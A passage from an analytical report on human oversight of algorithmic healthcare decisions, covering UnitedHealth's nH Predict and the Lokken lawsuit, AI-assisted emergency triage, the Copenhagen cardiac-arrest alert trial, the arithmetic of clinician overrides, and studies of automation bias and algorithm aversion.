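| Target | Leeway on Mr Reed's stay | Leeway across all 40 stays | Patients who could have six extra days |
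|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3% | 14.4 hours | 24 days | 4 |
| Within 1% | 4.8 hours | 8 days | 1 |

If the company applies the target to each patient, she can't give Mr Reed even one extra day under either version. If it applies the target to her average, as the word "overall" suggests, she can give him all six extra days, but under the 1% target she then has only two left for her other 39 patients. If three of them also needed six extra days, she would be 16 days over the limit and would have to send 16 other patients home a day early to get back within it.

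The case manager can also stay on target by referring Mr Reed to a medical director. If the director refuses the extra days, Mr Reed leaves on time and she meets her target without having refused him care herself. The rule that case managers may not deny care is meant to protect patients, but combined with a target, it gives her a reason to pass doubtful cases to someone who may. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that patients needed more time.

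A 1% target would be hard to meet honestly even if the software were right on average. Suppose that the stays patients need vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 7 days. The average for 40 patients then has a standard error of

7 / √40 ≈ 1.1 days

whereas 1% of a 20-day stay is 0.2 days. A case manager who gave every patient exactly the right number of days would land within 1% in only about one quarter in seven, and within 3% in about two quarters in five. To land within 1% in 95% of quarters, she would need about 4,700 patients. For a whole company, then, 1% could be a reasonable check on a forecast. When one person's job depends on it, the safest course is to follow the prediction.

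UnitedHealth has legitimate reasons to monitor how long patients stay. Most people would rather be at home, and a nursing home that charges by the day earns more if they stay. When the executive overseeing naviHealth asked on a company podcast "how do we get them out as soon as possible?", he may have had both in mind. A manager could reasonably question an employee whose patients always stayed a third longer than predicted. But a target for closeness to the prediction doesn't measure whether patients could manage after they left. Falls at home and hospital readmissions would be better measures of that.

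### What the lawsuit has decided so far

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the complaint, as summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, he spent a month in a nursing home before his doctor ordered physical therapy. Two and a half weeks later the insurer said he could safely go home, although a therapist had written that his muscles were paralysed and weak. He lost his appeal and stayed in the nursing home until he died about a year later, at a cost of about $150,000.

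His estate and another family sued in November 2023, in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, and more families have joined since. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse care, knew the tool was usually wrong, and counted on few patients appealing. The company denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on whether they are true.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws on which they relied. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the contractual duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the remaining question is whether they did, not whether Lokken needed more therapy. The court may have to decide whether a promise that physicians will decide requires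 them to have real authority or only formal authority.

The treatment of staff is therefore important evidence. UnitedHealth asked to begin with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, but the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in its *Order* (2025). The company then argued that case managers' performance measures were irrelevant because case managers cannot deny care. This argument is weak given the figures for Mr Reed, since a case manager under pressure can change which patients reach a medical director and when.

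Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins mostly sided with the families. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over evaluation, pay and discipline records from November 2017 onward for the case managers and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care. The company must also produce documents about the tool's purpose and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says such orders may lead to disclosure of how these tools work. This order lets UnitedHealth withhold the source code, data and rules, so it does not go that far.

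In the latest dispute, the families argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for plans worth less than promised. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. On 1 September 2026 Elkins allowed it to add that defence, moved the families' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October, and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The previous timetable, in the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

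### Denials, appeals and the "90% error rate"

The complaint's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. This is the share of appealed refusals that the families believe reviewers reversed, so, like Australia's review figures, it covers only people who objected. It also measures refusals, which the company says physicians, not the software, make.

The claim that only 0.2% of members appeal is even weaker, because the complaint's footnote attributes it to a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If exactly 80% did, reviewers overturned about 10% of all refusals. The share of refusals that were wrong could be from 10% to 98%, depending on how many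 of the unappealed ones were wrong.

According to the newsletter, federal investigators also examined refusals of nursing-home stays, and insurers reversed 97% of the appealed refusals that naviHealth had processed. Some reversals may reflect new medical records, but more refusals should have been upheld if physicians had assessed each of those patients carefully the first time.

In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers deny patients care after a hospital stay. Elkins wrote in her order that the report confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. She cited the increase to explain why older documents were relevant, not as a finding against the company.

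The increase is consistent with the families' case but doesn't isolate the software's effect. In July 2019, UnitedHealth adopted nH Predict and naviHealth began reviewing the company's members' care, which brought in new reviewers and procedures. The report also covers other tools, including one that UnitedHealth calls an "auto authorization model" and a proposed program to flag refusals that patients were likely to appeal.

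### Rules on individual assessment

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient. Medscape reports that insurers may not rely on an algorithm instead of the patient's circumstances, and that a physician or other suitable professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity. The reviewer has to consider the patient's medical history, the treating physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the federal Medicare agency, CMS, issued guidance with an example very close to nH Predict, saying that software may help predict how long a patient will stay but that an insurer can't end the stay on that prediction alone.

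In Walter's case, a medical director who relied only on the 16.6-day prediction would now be breaking the rule, but one who read her notes, found that she had recovered and also mentioned the prediction might not be. If a director reads the notes quickly and uses the prediction to settle his doubts, the file will look the same as if he had reached his own conclusion.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets similar requirements for state-regulated health plans and insurers. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's circumstances. An insurer's software must take account of the patient's clinical history, may not base its result solely on group data, and may not replace a clinician's decision. The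 restriction on group data does not rule out a tool like nH Predict, which applies such data to facts about one patient. The law would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because the Medicare Act overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

Neither rule mentions performance targets. Both apply when an insurer refuses care, and by then a target may already have influenced the case manager's review date and whether she approved more days or referred the patient to a physician. An insurer could comply with both rules and still rate its case managers on a 1% margin, provided that a physician properly assessed every patient they referred.

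## Emergency department triage in which the nurse may reject the recommendation

A triage nurse in an American emergency department has more discretion than naviHealth's case managers. She decides how urgent each new arrival is. If her hospital has software that recommends a level, she may choose a higher or lower one, and her choice takes effect.

### The Emergency Severity Index

Most of these nurses use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a triage score from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised it in the late 1990s, and 94% of American emergency departments use it, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse works through four questions in order:

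1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately? If so, the level is 1.
2. Is the patient at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
3. How many kinds of resources will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
4. Are the vital signs outside the safe range? If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

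Several blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets, dressings and crutches don't count.

Suppose a woman of 50 walks in with a cough, a fever and a pulse of 112. She needs no lifesaving treatment, and the nurse sees nothing else alarming. She will probably need blood tests and an X-ray, which makes her a level 3. But her pulse is above 100, the limit for adults, so the nurse must decide whether to move her up to level 2. The rules don't require either choice, and the handbook calls the final level "a summative clinical judgment".

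Nurses can lose control of that judgement even without software. According to the handbook, it is dangerous but not uncommon for colleagues to press the triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is crowded.

### How often nurses choose the wrong level

In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. They judged each triage level by the care the patient later received. In the table, "critical treatment" means a lifesaving measure, such as a breathing tube, or certain emergency drugs and procedures.

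| Level assigned | Not urgent enough if the patient | Too urgent if the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | used fewer than two kinds of resources and had no critical treatment |
| 2 | had a lifesaving measure within an hour of arrival | used fewer than two kinds of resources |
| 3 | had any critical treatment | used fewer than two kinds of resources |
| 4 | used two or more kinds, was admitted, or had any treatment on the researchers' list | used no resources |
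| 5 | used any resource, was admitted, or had any treatment on the list | – |

By this measure, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. The level was too urgent in 28.9% and not urgent enough in 3.3%. Of the patients who had critical treatment, 65.9% had been placed in level 1 or 2. The researchers classed the errors in about 8% of visits as meaningful. Error rates differed between departments, and Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk than White patients of receiving a level that was not urgent enough. These figures predate the version of the ESI that the Emergency Nurses Association released in 2023.

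The Kaiser method assesses the triage level using what happened afterwards, which the nurse could not know. Someone in a suicidal crisis may belong in level 2 because of what could happen next. If he sees a psychiatrist, has one blood test and goes home safely, the method counts that level as too urgent, partly because the hospital's records did not capture consultations consistently. When a nurse puts a man with worrying chest pain in level 3, the method counts the level as correct if he has a few tests and turns out to be well.

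Experts who review triage notes find a different pattern. In *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues, 2020), three clinicians reviewed 729 randomly chosen records from two hospitals without seeing the nurses' levels. The nurses' level matched the clinicians' in 59.8% of cases, but in only 41.4% on the boundary between levels 2 and 3, which separates patients at risk of sudden decline from stable ones. The Kaiser method would miss many of these errors because most high-risk patients do not collapse.

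Studies of children found higher error rates. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) also used automated measures and covered more than a million visits in northern California. MDedge reports that nurses chose the right level in 34.1% of visits, too urgent a level in 58.5%, and a level that was not urgent enough in 7.4%. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Two-thirds of pediatric mental health triage scores inaccurate* describes a study of 74,564 children's visits for mental or behavioural problems, in which 57% received too urgent a level. If those researchers also judged urgency by later treatment, some of the "errors" may resemble the one in the suicidal man's case.

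### How TriageGO and KATE choose a level

TriageGO and KATE are two of the machine-learning tools that recommend triage levels to American nurses. TriageGO, the model covered by *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, has a separate version for each hospital and predicts what will happen to the patient. It recommends level 1 or 2 if the predicted chance of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the predicted chance of admission.

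KATE, made by Mednition, predicts the ESI level itself. Ivanov and colleagues trained it on 147,052 past visits, using nurses' levels and, for some records, levels that clinicians had corrected. Its language software extracts medical terms from the triage notes and distinguishes "chest pain" from "denies chest pain". KATE combines these terms with vital signs, age and other details in a long series of decision trees, each built to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones.

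A disagreement between the nurse and the software means different things in the two designs. Suppose a healthy student has been vomiting for two days and needs blood tests and fluids through a drip. Those count as two resources, so she is ESI level 3. TriageGO might recommend level 4 because she is very unlikely to be admitted. The nurse and the software would then disagree even though the nurse had applied the ESI correctly and the software had correctly estimated her chance of admission. If KATE recommended level 4 for the same student, it would have assigned the wrong ESI level.

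TriageGO's recommendation appears within seconds in the nurse's existing triage software. An explanation beside it lists the facts that most influenced the result, so she can check whether it has missed something she knows. If she disagrees, she assigns a different level, and the evaluation does not mention any need for approval. Saha (2025) reports in *Emergency departments at Adventist HealthCare implement KATE AI* that KATE also works as a "second opinion" for nurses at three Adventist HealthCare hospitals.

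### TriageGO in three emergency departments

Taylor and colleagues published the main deployment study of TriageGO in *NEJM AI* in February 2025. It compared the 180 days before three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system introduced the tool with the 180 days after. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* reuses the study's data and gives these results for 174,648 visits. The figures for levels 1 and 2 are the remainder after subtracting the other levels from the total.

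| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Patients in levels 4 and 5 can often go to a fast-track area, so moving people out of level 3 can shorten their visits. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the software. These times cover the whole visit, not just the wait to see a doctor.

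The change in levels probably overstates the software's effect. The departments recorded about 12,400 more patients in levels 4 and 5, but they also had about 7,800 more visits in total. If all the extra visitors had mild problems, only about 4,500 patients would have needed to move down a level to produce the same figures. The researchers say faster care made room for the extra visits. But the rollout began in May 2021, so at least one department's "before" period probably included a pandemic winter, when many people with minor problems stayed away.

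The shift towards less urgent levels would be an improvement if nurses at Yale had been overrating patients as often as nurses at Kaiser, but dangerous if the software underrated patients and the nurses accepted its recommendations. The totals can't distinguish these possibilities. The economic evaluation doesn't report how often nurses accepted the recommendation, or whether the patients whose nurses rejected it fared better or worse than the software predicted.

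Money could also affect how free nurses remain to reject recommendations. According to the evaluation, the hospitals' operating margin rose by an estimated $12.6 million if most of their costs were fixed, or $0.9 million if costs rose with each visit. On the higher estimate, a hospital would have a strong reason to discourage nurses from rejecting recommendations that speed patients through, although nothing in the evaluation suggests that Yale did. Two of the evaluation's authors are entitled to royalties on the software, and the owner of the company that sells it paid for the evaluation.

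### Who was right when they disagreed

An agreement rate would show little about how well nurses use their freedom to reject the recommendation. In the invented table below, which covers 100 patients, the nurse and the software are about as accurate as Ivanov and colleagues found nurses (59.8%) and KATE (75.9%) to be. The number of patients both score correctly is a guess.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
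|---|---|---|
| **Nurse right** | 50 | 10 |
| **Nurse wrong** | 26 | 14 |

If the nurse accepts all 100 recommendations, 76 patients get the right level. If she rejects ten, that total rises to 86 if they are the ten patients for whom only she is right, but falls to 66 if only the software is right about all ten. Her agreement rate is 90% either way, so a hospital has to check each rejected recommendation to know whether overrides help its patients.

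KATE's developers had clinicians review 19,652 past visits, selected because an early version of KATE disagreed with the nurse's level. The clinicians kept the nurse's level in 40.5% of cases and changed it in 59.4%. A nurse who always deferred to that version would therefore have been wrong in at least two out of five of these disagreements, and in more if the clinicians sometimes chose a level that neither the nurse nor KATE had chosen.

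This is useful evidence that nurses and software each make mistakes the other avoids, but it comes from records alone. The reviewers could not see a patient sweating or struggling to speak, the kind of signs that would justify rejecting a recommendation. The nurses had chosen their levels without KATE, so the study doesn't show which recommendations they would have rejected. Mednition funded the work, and nearly all the authors were its employees or contractors. Two of the authors also contributed to the current ESI handbook.

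A later comparison at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York was less favourable to nurses. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that more than 500 nurses took part. During triage they predicted whether each patient would be admitted, and researchers compared their predictions with a model's. epocrates' summary of the 2025 study by Nover and colleagues gives accuracy over 46,912 visits as 81.6% for the nurses and 85.4% for the model. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not improve on the model alone.

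That result weakens the case for letting nurses correct forecasts of admission. It is less relevant to triage levels, because urgency and admission are different. Someone with a severe allergic reaction, for example, may need treatment within minutes and still go home the same day.

Two other studies report that software improved triage, but they compare whole groups of patients rather than individual cases where the nurse and the software disagreed. In *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm*, staff who received recommendations with written explanations had a mistriage rate of 0.9%, compared with 1.2% under the usual system. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* reports 61% lower odds of death with software-supported triage than with the Manchester Triage System, another five-level scale. Triage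 mostly changes the order in which patients receive care, so an effect that large needs confirmation elsewhere.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen of software that informed emergency dispatchers but left them free to act. The trial studied emergency calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. While they talked to a caller, the software analysed the conversation and estimated every second whether the patient's heart had stopped.

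When the estimate passed a threshold, the researchers randomly chose whether to show an alert on the dispatcher's screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who heeded it were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the software had flagged a cardiac arrest that a national registry later confirmed.

| | Alert displayed | Alert suppressed |
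|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |

The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15), and dispatchers were no faster with the alerts. They failed to recognise 22 arrests even though the alert was on their screens. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognised those 22 and responded to the others about 20 seconds sooner.

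The trial does not prove that the alerts were useless. It was designed to detect a ten-point improvement, but dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these arrests without alerts, so the greatest possible improvement was 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the effect between 1.6 points worse and 6.8 points better, so the alerts may have achieved most of the possible improvement or none of it. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would hide some of the benefit.

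The dispatchers had good reasons to doubt the software. About 82% of its alerts were false, and none came with an explanation, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*. The researchers concluded that they should have given the dispatchers more training. The trial therefore tested alerts that were unexplained and often false. TriageGO's recommendations come with explanations, so they might influence people more.

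Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had heeded every alert during the whole study, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to people whose hearts had not stopped. That is about 28 unnecessary responses for each extra arrest recognised, and a 2.7% increase in ambulances sent out with lights and sirens. These figures could support requiring dispatchers to obey the alerts. Many people would accept the extra responses, since a patient whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions within minutes.

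These gains are calculations, because dispatchers in the trial did not have to follow the alerts. Even if a rule sent an ambulance automatically, the dispatcher would still have to find out what was happening and persuade a frightened caller to start chest compressions. Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests but began instructing the caller in compressions in only 64.8%.

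## Experiments on people who may override a score

A nurse who may override a score can correct its mistakes, but she can also change a correct score to a wrong one. Patients benefit only if she corrects more scores than she gets wrong this way, or if her corrections prevent more harm than her mistakes cause.

### The arithmetic of an override

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient needs an urgent review, and suppose that both kinds of error do equal harm. An override reverses the software's answer, so it either corrects an error or creates one. If staff override a share r of the outputs, and a share p of those overrides corrects an error, accuracy changes by

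rp − r(1 − p) = r(2p − 1)

If staff override the score for 10% of 1,000 patients, they make 100 overrides. If 60% of those overrides are right, staff correct 60 errors and create 40, so 20 more patients get the right answer and accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. If 40% are right, accuracy falls by 2 points.

Staff therefore need to be right in more than half of their overrides, which is hard when the software is usually right. If it is right about 80% of patients, staff who overrode it at random would be right in only 20% of their overrides.

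Errors rarely do equal harm, though. Let m be the harm of missing a patient who needs a review, and f the harm of reviewing one who doesn't. Changing a "no" to a "yes" reduces harm on average if pm > (1 − p)f, which means

p > f / (f + m)

The threshold for changing a "yes" to a "no" is m / (f + m). If missing a patient does nine times as much harm as a needless review, the threshold is 10% for changing a "no" to a "yes" and 90% for changing a "yes" to a "no".

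| 100 overrides | Share that are right | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "no" to "yes" | 40% | 40 × 9 = 360 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 300 units less harm |
| From "yes" to "no" | 60% | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 9 = 360 | 300 units more harm |

The overrides in the first row make decisions less accurate but still help patients. This is a good argument for the British rule that a nurse's concern can increase the care an early warning score requires but not reduce it. The argument is weaker for allocating livers and home-care budgets, because giving one patient too much also harms whoever goes without.

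### Clinicians against formulas

The case against discretion goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. The formula did at least as well in all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 such studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly better in eight. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as 60% correct against 50%. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

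The experts usually had more information than the formula. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted students' college grades from test scores, questionnaires and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude test and school grades did as well for women and better for men. The experts' experience and training made little difference across the 136 studies. Formulas do well partly because, unlike people, they always give the same facts the same weight.

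These studies compared a person with a formula, whereas a nurse who can override a score has both. But Grove and Meehl also drew a conclusion about overrides. The expert and the formula are right equally often when they agree, so if the expert is no more accurate overall, she is right in at most half of the cases where they disagree. Her p is therefore at most 50%.

That applies to a nurse who would replace every score with her own opinion. Most nurses would accept most scores and object to a few, which the comparisons did not test. Grove and Meehl excluded some studies in which experts could decline to predict the hard cases, because a formula that had to predict every case would have been at a disadvantage.

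Field studies are more relevant to the question, but the best-known ones concern courts. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

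A judge may know something the score leaves out, and nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have fled. The racial gap is harder to defend. The public may also blame judges for a release that ends badly, which gives them a reason to be cautious that has little to do with accuracy. A nurse who fears blame would probably lean towards more care, which may be wasteful but is usually less dangerous than too little.

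### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overrides. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but we learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. It doesn't include broken legs because they are rare, but there are many rare facts, and together they may affect a sizeable group of people.

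Mrs Hale's husband going into hospital is a fact of this kind, and so is the dialysis catheter Adam Hart saw below his patient's collarbone. Both are easy to verify and have fairly predictable consequences. Grove and Meehl warn that most supposed broken legs are hard to verify and have unpredictable consequences. A parole board that thinks a prisoner's new girlfriend will keep him out of trouble may be wrong about the girlfriend and about her effect on him. People also remember only the times they would have beaten the formula.

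Even so, some of a doctor's overrides may be good when her overall record is poor. Suppose she disagrees with a formula about 100 patients. For ten of them, she has noticed a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, and she is right about nine. For the other 90, she has weighed the same facts differently, and she is right about 38. If she overrides the formula for all 100, she corrects 47 errors and creates 53, which leaves six more errors than following the formula would. If she overrides it only for the ten, she corrects nine errors and creates one, which leaves eight fewer.

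Grove and Meehl suggested that experts should generally trust the formula and set a high threshold for departing from it, though they knew of no study that had tested this. A hospital could apply the idea by asking a nurse who overrides a score to name a fact the score left out. "Dialysis catheter" would be an acceptable reason, but "looks sicker than a 4" might not be, although an experienced nurse's unease can be a sign of a real problem.

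Another option is to include the clinician's unease as an input to the formula. Aegisdottir (2006) gives the example of a therapist who senses that a client may be suicidal, rates the risk on a scale, and lets a statistical model combine the rating with other data. This uses what the therapist knows without letting her make the final decision. It would be risky where staff compete for scarce resources, since American transplant hospitals used to inflate this kind of rating.

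### The hotline workers who saw wrong scores

The best field evidence for overrides comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing workers on its child-abuse hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports to investigate. If the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, which a worker could override only with a supervisor's approval.

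*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied 11,802 reports, some of which had wrong scores because database queries had mistakenly returned zeros. It compared the score on the worker's screen with the one the software should have shown. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because the county later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

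Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those wrongly given that label. They were therefore more likely to reject a wrong label than a right one, but they still accepted most of the wrong ones.

Workers can reject wrong labels at a higher rate than right ones even when most of the labels they reject are right. If 200 of 1,000 mandatory labels were wrong, workers would have rejected 340 labels at the rates above, and 86 of those (about 25%) would have been wrong. But "right" in this study only means that the label matched what the software would have produced without the fault. More than half of all investigations ended without the county offering services, so many of the other 254 rejections may have been sensible.

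De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the call and open the records that the software had misread. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed, and people who start later may not do as well. The study examined an unplanned fault after the fact, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered.

Although this result comes from child welfare, a ward nurse who can see both the patient and the chart is in a similar position. An advice nurse who can't see the caller would have less information. The result is especially relevant to Arkansas, where nurses could not restore care hours when the software reportedly failed to count cerebral palsy.

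### Clinicians given wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms. An omission error is failing to act because the software raised no alarm, and a commission error is acting on its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research linking over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure, both familiar to triage nurses. Having to answer to others for a decision reduces over-reliance.

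In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A radiologist who copied those 40 suggestions would have been right 70% of the time. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how often the radiologists were right, calculated by applying their accuracy rates to the same mix of correct and wrong suggestions.

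| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

All the radiologists were free to reject any suggestion. On these estimates, the first two groups were less accurate than if they had copied every suggestion, and the most experienced group was about one percentage point more accurate. The most experienced group did better than copying only because the advice was poor. If only 10% of the suggestions had been wrong and these radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 79% of the time, compared with 90% for copying.

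Explanations are a popular remedy. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested them on clinicians diagnosing why patients were struggling to breathe. According to Physician's Weekly, the study had 457 participants. They judged two written cases without help and then six with an AI model's prediction, including three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Accuracy rose by 4.4% with the normal model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3% with the biased one. On those figures, the help would lower accuracy overall if the biased model supplied more than 28% of the predictions (4.4 / 15.7).

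The explanations did not prevent the damage. Some plainly showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Hospitals may therefore be wrong to rely on a line of explanation beside a triage recommendation to keep nurses alert.

Training physicians to use AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, reports a randomised trial in which AI-trained physicians could choose whether to consult a chatbot's advice. Only one group's advice contained errors. A newsletter by Patel gives what appear to be the trial's results. The control group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The group given faulty advice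 scored 14 points lower, and its first choice of diagnosis was correct less often, by 18.3 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the gap measures the harm done by errors in that advice, although Patel presents it as harm from using AI.

Other recent studies found smaller effects. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee radiologists made 150 assessments of breast images with a correct AI estimate and 150 with a deliberately wrong one. They chose the right next step for the patient 84.0% of the time with correct estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Trainees earliest in their residency accounted for most of the decline in diagnostic accuracy. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study, had participants interpret X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Correct feedback improved their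 accuracy by 13.4 points, and incorrect feedback reduced it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 among students. Answering first may have made participants less susceptible to incorrect feedback, but the study did not compare this with showing the feedback from the start.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, adds that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check. That is a reason to prefer simple scores, which a nurse can check by hand.

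Doctors can also underuse good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a chatbot. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Current models are much stronger, but doctors won't benefit from that if they ignore the models' good answers.

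All these experiments used images or written cases, and none tested an acuity or triage score on real patients. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* is cautious about applying such results even to ultrasound, because nobody has run a comparable experiment on people who scan patients in real time. The experiments are even further from nursing, because a written case contains everything the participant can know about the patient. A nurse at the bedside can notice a catheter or ask about the patient's husband. The main reason to let nurses override a score is that they may learn facts it omits, and the experiments leave out most such cases. They also leave out things that can discourage an override, such as having to phone a doctor or receiving a lower performance score. Nurses at the bedside might therefore notice more errors than these results suggest, but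 correct a smaller share of those they notice.

### How much control people want

People may refuse to use a forecast they can't change. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict how well school students had done in a maths test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

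| What participants could do to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (288 people)** | |
| Nothing | 32% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| **Second experiment (816 people)** | |
| Nothing | 47% |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 | 68% |

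Participants found being able to adjust the model's predictions slightly almost as attractive as being able to adjust them five times as much. Those who could adjust the predictions also predicted more accurately and earned more than those who could not, mainly because more of them used the model.

An earlier study by the same researchers found that most people were happy to use a model until they saw it make mistakes, a reaction they call algorithm aversion. This may explain some of the apparent conflict with *Algorithm appreciation*, in which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Nurses who use a score every day will see many of its mistakes.

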